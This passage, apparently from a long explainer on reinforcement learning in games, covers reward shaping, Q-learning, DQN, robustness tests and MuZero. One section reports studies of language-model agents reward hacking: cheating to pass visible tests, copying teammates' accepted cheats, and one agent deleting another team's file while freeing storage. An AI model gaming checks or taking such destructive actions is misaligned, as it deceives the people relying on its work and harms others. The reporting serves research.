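| B | Cell 1, key | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
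| B | Cell 2, key | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| B | Cell 3, key | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| B | Level ends | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Discounted total | | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0 |

The player still gets an immediate reward of 0.45 for picking up the key. But if it then walks back and forth forever, it gets −0.05 at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of −0.45. Picking up the key and walking back and forth is now worth 0 and winning is worth 0.66, the same as without shaping.

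A one-time bonus when the key disappears would also be safe here, because the player needs the key anyway. But if the game had a second key that opened nothing, a large enough bonus would make a detour to that key worthwhile. With a potential, the designer doesn't have to check for such cases. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that the only other change to the reward that is safe without further assumptions about the game is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work by identifying every change that leaves the best policies of a particular task the same.

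The proof shows that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but an agent may still take a long time to find that policy. If the potential increased towards the door even for a player without the key, the agent would first get rewards for walking the wrong way. For simple agents that keep a table of values, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the table's starting values, so a good potential speeds up learning but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

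The designer still has to know which situations are promising, such as holding a key. Many designers also use shaping rewards that don't guarantee the best policy will stay the same. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used these simpler rewards.

### The boat that didn't finish

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

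In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The agent learned well from the reward it was trained on. Its circling in the lagoon works just like the walk between cells 0 and 1, and DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of shaping that isn't potential-based. The game's designers chose the points, so using an existing score doesn't protect researchers from this problem.

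Clark and Amodei suggest three remedies. The agent could imitate recordings of people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge its play during training, and even a little feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also learn from many similar games that races usually reward finishing, though it might carry over the wrong lesson. For example, if it learned from racing games that leaving the road does little harm, it could also leave the road where doing so is dangerous.

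### How often current agents exploit their scoring

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and now use the term for language-model agents too. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

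Instructions and what agents see teammates do also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When these agents then got a new problem with no earlier work to see, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen a cheat.

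Neither study used video games, so their figures don't measure how often an agent would exploit a game's score. The agents in these studies could also understand written instructions, whereas the agent steering the boat had only points to go on. Many of the agents in the studies still took a shortcut when the check allowed it.

### Learning the reward from human comparisons

People can often recognise good play even when they can't write a reward for it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used this ability to train agents without a reward from the environment. A person watches two clips of the agent playing, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains on the rewards the model predicts, while people continue to compare new clips.

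The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 3 and 1, the probability that the person picks the first clip is 0.88. If the person picks the second, training lowers the first total and raises the second. To avoid wasting people's time, the system trains several reward models and asks about the clips on which their predictions differ most, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains.

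Christiano and colleagues tested the method on the seven Atari games that Mnih and colleagues had used, with about 5,500 human comparisons per game. They covered the score on the screen and withheld the signal that a game had ended, since either could have revealed part of the goal. The agents learned to play most of the games, though they often did worse than agents trained on the real score. In Q*bert, the agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

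In the racing game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points. The people comparing clips favoured any progress towards overtaking, so their choices in effect acted as a shaping reward.

This method relies on the people who judge the clips to know the rules. In the Atari experiments, raters got a one- or two-sentence description of each game. Suppose a rater compares two clips from the key-and-door game. In the first, the player walks left towards the key, and in the second it walks right without the key. A rater who knows that the door is locked will pick the first clip, but one who mistakes the red square for an open exit will pick the second, and the agent will learn to walk up to a locked door.

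Comparisons also give little information for the time they take, and they can't help with parts of a game that the agent never reaches. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) addressed both problems by adding recordings of human play. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, and the reward model treated clips from them as better than the agent's own. This assumption fails once the agent plays better than the person in the recordings. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games.

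An agent can exploit a learned reward as the boat exploited its points. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on reward models that no longer received corrections from people. In some games, the predicted reward rose during training while the real score fell.

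## Learning from the screen and the score

After an agent receives a reward, it still has to work out which of its actions led to that reward. A model-free agent does this without predicting what the game will do next. It learns from experience how much future reward each action tends to bring, or adjusts its policy directly. Many Atari agents use a model-free method called Q-learning, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

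### Q-learning in the key-and-door game

Q-learning estimates an action value Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. This value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. With the correct values, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest value.

The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation,

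Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In other words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can't calculate this expectation. But it can take the action, see which r and s′ follow, and move its estimate part of the way towards the result:

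Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If the action ends the game, there is no next state, so the agent uses r alone.

Suppose an agent plays the key-and-door game with a reward of 1 for finishing, a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. Its table has 21 entries, one for each of three buttons in seven states, and all of them start at 0. At first the agent presses buttons at random. Every reward is 0 and so is every entry, so the updates change nothing, even when the player picks up the key. Random pressing takes 39 presses on average to get through the door. The last of these presses finally changes an entry, the one for button B in cell 3 with the key:

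0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

The next time the player walks from cell 2 to cell 3 with the key, it arrives in a state whose best action is worth 0.5. The value of that step becomes

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

The value of the final press then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The table shows how the values grow if the agent takes the shortest route every time.

| Press | 1 success | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Correct value |
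|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in cell 1, no key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.409 | 0.652 | 0.656 |
| B in cell 0, key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.604 | 0.728 | 0.729 |
| B in cell 1, key | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.405 | 0.766 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| B in cell 2, key | 0 | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0.731 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| B in cell 3, key | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each success spreads the learned value back by only one button press, so fetching the key has no value until the fifth success. If a reward came 500 actions after the decisive one, this procedure would need about 500 successes before the decisive action's value changed. A real learner also wanders and has to find out that the other buttons are worse.

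An agent can speed this up by adding the rewards from several steps before consulting the table. With three-step updates, the first success would immediately raise the last three presses to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) explain in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that longer updates rely less on the agent's own inaccurate estimates but vary more from one game to the next.

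The agent also has to keep trying actions that look worse, since its estimates may be wrong. In the usual method, ε-greedy exploration, the agent chooses a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Random actions don't spoil the estimates, because the update uses the value of the best next action even if the agent then takes a different one.

### The deep Q-network

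A table can't cope with Atari, because it would have to learn the value of every sequence of images from scratch, even if two differed by a single pixel. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that can carry what it learns over to similar screens. The result is the deep Q-network, or DQN. The 2013 version works like this:

1. **Input frames.** The program converts each 210 × 160 colour frame to grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. It then stacks the last four frames to show movement.
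2. **Network.** Two layers of filters pick out visual patterns, and a layer of 256 units combines them. The output is one Q value for each valid action, of which there are between 4 and 18.
3. **Random exploration.** The agent starts by acting entirely at random. Over the first million frames, ε falls from 1 to 0.1, where it stays.
4. **Replay memory.** The agent stores each situation with the action it took, the reward and the situation that followed. The memory holds the most recent million frames.
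5. **Update.** The agent draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network's weights to make its prediction errors on them smaller.

The replay memory lets the agent learn from the same step many times. In the key-and-door game, an agent that won once and then learned from its five presses in reverse order would immediately give each press a value, from 0.5 for the last to 0.021 for the first. DQN samples steps in random order, so it needs more updates to do this, but one win is still enough.

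Random sampling also keeps the training data varied. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and an agent that currently prefers to go left sees mostly the left side of the screen. If it learned only from its latest steps, it could forget what to do on the right. Mnih and colleagues warn that such feedback loops can leave the agent stuck playing poorly or make its estimates grow without limit.

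The 2015 version added a target network. Because a network's predictions for successive screens tend to change together, raising the value of one screen can also raise the target it is meant to reach. To keep the target still for a while, the agent calculates it with a frozen copy of the network and refreshes the copy from time to time. If θ stands for the current weights and θ⁻ for the frozen ones, the agent tries to reduce

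(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))².

DQN still tends to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose three buttons are each worth 0.5, but the network's estimates are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The update uses the highest estimate, 0.6, and passes the error back to earlier actions. Double DQN, from 2016, reduces this problem by choosing the best next action with the current network and taking that action's value from the frozen network, which may not have the same error.

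### Results on 49 games

In 2013, after 10 million frames of training per game, DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In February 2015, DeepMind published a test of DQN on 49 games in *Nature*. The team trained a separate network for each game but used the same design and settings throughout.

To compare games with different scoring systems, the team used a scale on which random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester as 100%:

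100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

If random play earns 1.7 points in Breakout and an expert earns 30.5, an agent with 123 points has a normalised score of 421%.

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games and scored above 75% of a human tester's level in more than half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and knock out bricks. DQN's performance fell severely without replay.

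DQN was therefore "human-level" in many of the games but not all. It did very badly in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that it had almost nothing to learn from. The key-and-door agent had the same problem before its first win.

### Higher scores and less practice

Researchers then improved DQN piece by piece. An agent called Rainbow combined several of these improvements, including Double DQN, multi-step updates and a replay memory that favours steps with large prediction errors. *Agent57* (2020) introduced the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The agent's controller adjusts how much it explores and how far ahead it considers rewards.

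Agent57 needed a great deal of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored 3,094 points in Alien after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, which is about 48 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The paper's own agent, MEME, scored 41,049 in Alien after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play. In Asterix, MEME scored higher after 200 million frames than Agent57 did after 90 billion.

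The Atari 100K benchmark allows far less practice. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates to 1.85 hours of play per game. The benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory.

The best-known model-free agent on this benchmark is BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", from 2023. It has a much larger network than DQN and periodically resets part of it to avoid fitting its early experience too closely. To learn more from each step, it makes up to eight updates per action, compared with DQN's one update for every four actions. The average of the middle half of its results, which limits the effect of extreme scores, is 1.045, where 1 is human level. But it beats the human score in only 12 of the 26 games, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via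 Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

Feigenbaum and colleagues tested whether an even larger network would help. With two updates per action to save computing time, BBF scored 0.84 on the same measure. A single network about five times the size scored only 0.72, probably because it overfitted. Five networks of the original size scored 0.96 when the agent averaged their estimates, since their separate errors partly cancel out. The five networks took about eight times as much computing as one BBF network. The best agent on the benchmark in mid-2025, EfficientZero V2, planned with a learned model, so it was not model-free.

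Some newer agents make fewer decisions, each covering more steps. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, a descendant of Rainbow that learns skills lasting many steps and chooses between these and single actions. In the key-and-door game, a skill such as "keep going right" would reduce the five decisions to two, so the value of winning would pass back through fewer decisions. Wayfarer has the best results on ten especially difficult Atari games among agents that learn from one copy of a game at a time rather than many in parallel.

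Agents trained on a single game still do well against general-purpose models. *AtariBench* (2026) compared such agents on 16 games with models that can read images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The specialised agents came first in 14 games, though stronger general models have appeared since.

### Changing the game after training

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned the rules. The 21 numbers in the finished table for the key-and-door game would have been different under different rules. But the agent can't use them to predict what the screen will look like after a press, and nothing in the table links the key to the door.

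Suppose someone swaps buttons A and B after training, when the agent is no longer learning. The agent presses A to fetch the key but moves right instead, and it keeps pressing A until it is stuck at the locked door. A player who understood the game would notice the swap after one press and use each button in place of the other from then on. To adapt, the table agent would have to relearn its entries one by one.

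Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested Atari agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They couldn't edit the games' source code, so they changed values in the console's memory during play. Most of their changes make a game easier or alter only its appearance, so that a drop in score can't simply mean the game became harder.

The researchers took agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games and tested them, without further training, on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents included DQN and two that adjust a policy directly, PPO and IMPALA. For comparison, they recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and an altered version for 15 minutes each, in that order. The table gives scores before and after some of the changes.

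| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still in a line | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
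| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did worse in Ms. Pac-Man and slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player. IMPALA's performance dropped least of the three agents in the table, but it fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

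In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents rely on this clue. When the opponent stands still, they lose it and miss a ball that is in plain view. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a pattern that works in training but isn't part of how the game works. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice didn't reveal the problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

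In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching enemies also earns points. Blüml and colleagues found that agents favoured fighting over the rescue. Without enemies, the way to the baby was safe, but the PPO and IMPALA agents scored nothing.

### How fair the human comparison is

The people in the study were beginners, and in most of the original games they scored far below the agents. Blüml and colleagues therefore measure each player's change relative to random play, which scores −20.6 in Pong. DQN fell by 86%, from 39.6 points above random in the original game to 5.6 in the modified one, while people improved by 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4. DQN's score in the modified game was still about the same as people's in the original.

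People also had some advantages. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights were fixed, and they already knew that stationary cars are easier to avoid than moving ones. They always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. With as few as eight people per game, some averages are very uncertain. In Frostbite, the 95% confidence interval for the altered game runs from 1,369 to 15,306 points. These factors make the size of the human gains hard to interpret, but they don't explain why agents that scored thousands of points in Kangaroo scored almost zero when the danger was removed.

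Another possible explanation is that the agents knew how to play but couldn't recognise what they saw. A network that has never seen a red ball may not treat it as a ball. The researchers tested agents that receive simplified images marking where the objects are, which removes the effect of colour. One of these agents scored 259 in normal Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball. But in Kangaroo, its score fell from 8,425 to 0 when the enemies were removed. Poor recognition can therefore explain some of the failures, but not those that remain when the agent is shown where the objects are.

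Some changes also raised scores. When certain enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. In Freeway, IMPALA crossed the road slightly more often once the cars stopped. What these agents learned sometimes carries over to a changed game, but it's hard to predict when.

### Training on varied games

One reply is that these agents failed because they were trained on only one version of each game. An agent that always faces the same Pong opponent can keep scoring by tracking the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. If the opponent sometimes stood still during training, this shortcut would lose points and the agent would have to track the ball.

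In CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically, agents that train on more levels do better on levels they haven't seen. But in the original game the coin is always at the far right of the level, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it in a 2022 experiment, agents often ran past it to the end. The agents had learned to cope with new obstacles by training on thousands of different levels, but they could still learn to go right instead of learning to get the coin. Blüml and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that varied levels don't prevent the problem.

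*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots, similarly concludes that more training data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation. For CoinRun, that would mean levels with the coin in different places. Factors other than varied training also matter, since IMPALA kept more of its performance than DQN although both had trained on unchanged games.

Training on modified Atari games is also becoming faster. *JAXtari* (2026) introduces versions of the games that are easy to modify and can train an agent on 100 million steps in under an hour. PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified games rarely improved on modified ones, much as in the earlier study. The researchers propose training on modified games too, to discourage shortcuts. Agents would then need to be tested on different modifications, because doing well on those they had practised wouldn't show that they could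 handle new ones.

The key-and-door game shows that what an agent learns depends on what varies between training levels. If the key is sometimes to the left of the player and sometimes to the right, an agent can no longer succeed by always pressing A first. It has to learn to move towards the yellow square. But if A means left in every training level, the agent will still fail when someone swaps the buttons. A designer who anticipates this failure can prevent it by swapping the buttons in some of the training levels, with enough information on the screen for the agent to tell which is which.

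## Learning a model of the game and planning with it

A world model is a learned predictor of how a game responds to actions. An agent can use one to work out where a series of button presses would lead without making them. In the key-and-door game, the simplest world model is a list with one entry for each button in each state, giving the state that followed and the reward. The newcomer's first eleven presses fill 11 of the 21 entries, and these happen to include every step of the shortest solution, which takes five presses. An agent that kept this list could find that solution by searching the list after one win, whereas in the earlier Q-learning example, fetching the key had no value until the fifth win.

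Like the table of Q values, such a list doesn't work for Atari or chess. MuZero instead trains a network that can predict the results of actions in situations it has never recorded, and uses those predictions to search ahead.

### How MuZero replaces AlphaZero's rules

MuZero is based on AlphaZero, which chooses each move by building a tree of possible continuations. The root is the current position, each branch is a move, and each further node is the position after that move. A neural network estimates how good each position is and which moves are worth exploring. Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three places where AlphaZero's search also needs the rules.

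| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The position after a move | An exact simulator computes it | A learned function predicts a substitute for it |
| The available moves | The simulator rules out illegal moves at every node | The environment rules out illegal moves at the root only |
| The end of the game | The simulator stops the search there and supplies the result | The search can continue past the end, and the network predicts the result |

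Because of the last replacement, MuZero may consider a fourth and fifth move in a line of play that ended in checkmate on the third. To keep this from doing harm, the training procedure treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should predict the same result however many moves follow.

### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks that learn together:

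- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Here k is the number of imagined steps. To look five presses ahead, the program uses h once and then g five times, each time starting from the latest hidden state. It never produces an image of the screen.

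For Atari games, h receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. The actions help because pressing a button doesn't always have a visible effect. The resulting hidden state is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. Nothing in the training requires these numbers to resemble the screen or the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the agent can make up its own version of the rules, as long as that version helps it plan accurately.

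MuZero's original dynamics function returns a single next state for each action, so it can't represent the roll of a die. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later versions for games of chance, large sets of actions and learning from recorded data.

### Searching with the model

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree one node at a time. Adding a node is called a simulation and takes three steps:

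1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the action with the highest score until it reaches a point that the tree doesn't yet cover.
2. **Expansion.** It uses g and f once each to add a node there, with a predicted reward, policy and value.
3. **Backup.** It adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the discounted value of the new node, and uses the total to update the average value of each action on the path.

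The score of an action a in hidden state s is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found for the action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the probability that the network's policy gives to the action. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have taken the action from this node, and N(s) is the total for all actions. The factor c is

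c = 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652),

which is practically 1.25 at first and only 1.29 after 800 simulations.

Suppose that early in training, the network favours button B at the start of the key-and-door game because its few wins all ended with several presses of B. After nine simulations, the search might look like this:

| Button | P, from the network | Simulations so far | Q, average value | Score |
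|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.59 |

The next simulation takes A, although the network's policy gives B twice the probability of A. The second part of an action's score shrinks each time the search takes that action, so the search eventually tries the other actions too.

When the search ends, MuZero chooses its real action according to how many simulations began with each action. If 40 of 50 simulations began with A, the search policy gives A a probability of 0.8. The network had given B a higher probability than A, and it learns from the search's correction.

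### From a stored game to an update

For every step of each game it plays, MuZero stores the observation, the action, the reward, the search policy π and the search's value estimate ν. Suppose one stored game is the five-press solution, with a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.9. A training step that begins at the start of this game works as follows.

The representation function encodes the first screen. The dynamics function then goes through the five stored actions, and the program compares the predictions after each one with these targets:

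| Imagined step | Action | Reward target | Value target | Policy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.66 | Mostly A |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.73 | Mostly B |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.81 | Mostly B |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0.90 | Mostly B |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1.00 | Mostly B |
| 5 | B | 1 | 0 | None |

The reward targets are the rewards that the game gave, and the policy targets are the stored search policies. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari games, which can last half an hour, it combines the next ten rewards with the search's estimate of what follows:

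zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀,

where u is an observed reward. The program adds up the errors over all the imagined steps k, from 0 to K:

loss = Σ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖².

Here K is 5, and the last term, with its own constant c, penalizes large weights θ. The program then adjusts the weights of all three networks together to reduce this loss.

The first screen is the only one the model receives. To predict the reward on the fifth press, it has to keep a record in its hidden state that the first press was A. Another stored game might begin with C and then B four times, ending at a locked door with no reward. The last four presses are the same in both games, so the model can predict both rewards correctly only if its hidden state reflects whether the player has the key. MuZero can learn the link between the key and the door this way because the link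 affects the reward. Its hidden state doesn't need to record that the key was yellow, since the color doesn't affect the reward.

A real update used 1,024 such sequences in Atari and 2,048 in board games. Each full training run had a million updates, during which other copies of the program kept playing new games with the latest networks.

MuZero still relies on the environment to supply the legal moves at the root, signal the end of the game and provide the outcome or score. For chess, its designers also encoded each move in separate layers for the starting square, the destination and the type of promotion, so the dynamics function doesn't have to learn that a move takes a piece from one square to another.

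### Results from 2019 and 2020

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go, it slightly exceeded AlphaZero even though its network did less computing for each node. For each board game, DeepMind used 16 of Google's AI chips for training and 1,000 to generate games.

MuZero used 50 simulations per search in Atari. The table compares its scores on 57 games with those of model-free agents, on the scale where a human tester scores 100%.

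| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| R2D2, model-free | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER, model-free | 200 million | 431% | Not reported |
| Rainbow, model-free | 200 million | 231% | Not reported |

MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by searching old positions again with its latest networks. The new searches produce better policy targets without any further play.

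More planning helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. DeepMind reported in its announcement that MuZero gained more than 1,000 points of Elo, a measure of playing strength, in Go when its time per move rose from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues compare this to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. AlphaZero, which has a perfect simulator, improved at almost the same rate. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more simulations, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell a little. The researchers suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

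The trained Atari agents also played well with a single simulation, which means following the network's policy without looking ahead. By then the policy had learned much of what the searches had found. Search still mattered during training. A similar network trained on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning and no search improved more slowly and reached a much lower score.

### Right values from a wrong model

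The comparison with AlphaZero shows that MuZero can plan in Go as if it had been given the rules, but its model may not contain them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that MuZero's training has no separate target for the predicted next state. The model can therefore predict values correctly even when its predicted states don't match those of the real game.

Researchers call a model value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct values for those policies. Suppose a model of the key-and-door game is right except that its door is always open. The model is value-equivalent for the policy of pressing A and then B four times, because it correctly predicts a value of 0.66 at the start. It is not value-equivalent for the policy of pressing B three times, since it predicts 0.81 and the real value is 0.

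Each policy added to the set rules out more of these faulty models. If the set of policies and possible value functions is large enough, only the true dynamics remain. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses a variant of MuZero's loss in these terms.

An agent that plans with the open-door model will choose the three presses of B, because 0.81 is more than 0.66. It will then get stuck at the door, and training on the failed attempt will correct the model. But an agent that always fetches the key, and never considers another plan, can keep the mistake forever.

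### Does MuZero learn the rules?

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model stays accurate when the player behaves differently. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. Then they compared the total reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the reward from the real environment.

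The model's predictions for the agent's own way of playing were very accurate a step or two ahead, but the errors grew with every further step. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of four actions in Breakout and the landing task, and every sequence of eight in the pole task. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. Such errors limit planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives it a low value.

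The researchers also had the agents plan without help from their learned policy, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising.

| Task | Search without the learned policy | Search with the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Some success, but far less than with the true dynamics | Better than the policy alone |
| Landing a spacecraft | Failed | Better than the policy alone |
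| Breakout | Failed | No better than the policy alone |

He and colleagues conclude that the policy saves time by pointing the search to good actions and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. They suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the networks a richer way to represent values and policies.

This was a harder test than MuZero's normal search. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. They also didn't test board games, where MuZero's planning works best.

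In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games, 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and on three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. Adding it had little overall effect on playing strength.

The pictures show what happens when MuZero breaks rules that it lacks during search. In one Gomoku search, the program considered placing a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded board became blurry. In another branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

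In both board games, the decoded positions followed the real game closely even when the model predicted everything from the first move onwards. In Atari, the decoded images stayed close to the real screen for five steps, the number used in training, and then drifted, with moving objects blurring or disappearing. These images can understate what the model has learned, though. The decoder couldn't show the ball in Breakout even for the current screen, yet the agent scored 359 points, so its hidden state must have contained useful information about the ball.

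Errors in the model also do less damage than the pictures suggest, because the search averages many predictions. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so their average was much more accurate than a single prediction. Even so, scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the agents used thousands of simulations per move, while scores in Go and Gomoku kept rising.

MuZero's model is reliable mainly in situations similar to those in games it has played, whereas a built-in rule applies in every situation. The range of situations where the model is reliable is large for a board game with a clear display and much smaller for Breakout.

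### Learning to predict the screen as well

Before an agent first wins the key-and-door game, every reward is 0. A model that predicts only rewards and values can fit this experience perfectly by always predicting 0, without learning that blue moves or that yellow can disappear. A model that also has to predict the screen can learn both from the first few presses.

DreamerV3 works this way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced it in a preprint that appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Its model compresses each observation into a compact representation and predicts the next representation from the agent's actions. From the result it predicts the reward, whether the game continues, and the original observation. The training loss is

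L = L(prediction) + L(dynamics) + 0.1 · L(representation).

The first part penalises errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and whether the game continues. The second trains the model to predict the next representation, and the third encourages representations that are easy to predict.

The agent then learns inside the model's predictions, which researchers call training in imagination:

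1. The program takes a situation from a stored game.
2. A policy network, the actor, chooses an action.
3. The model predicts the next representation, the reward and whether the game continues.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until it has an imagined sequence of 16 steps.
5. A value network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come after the sequence.
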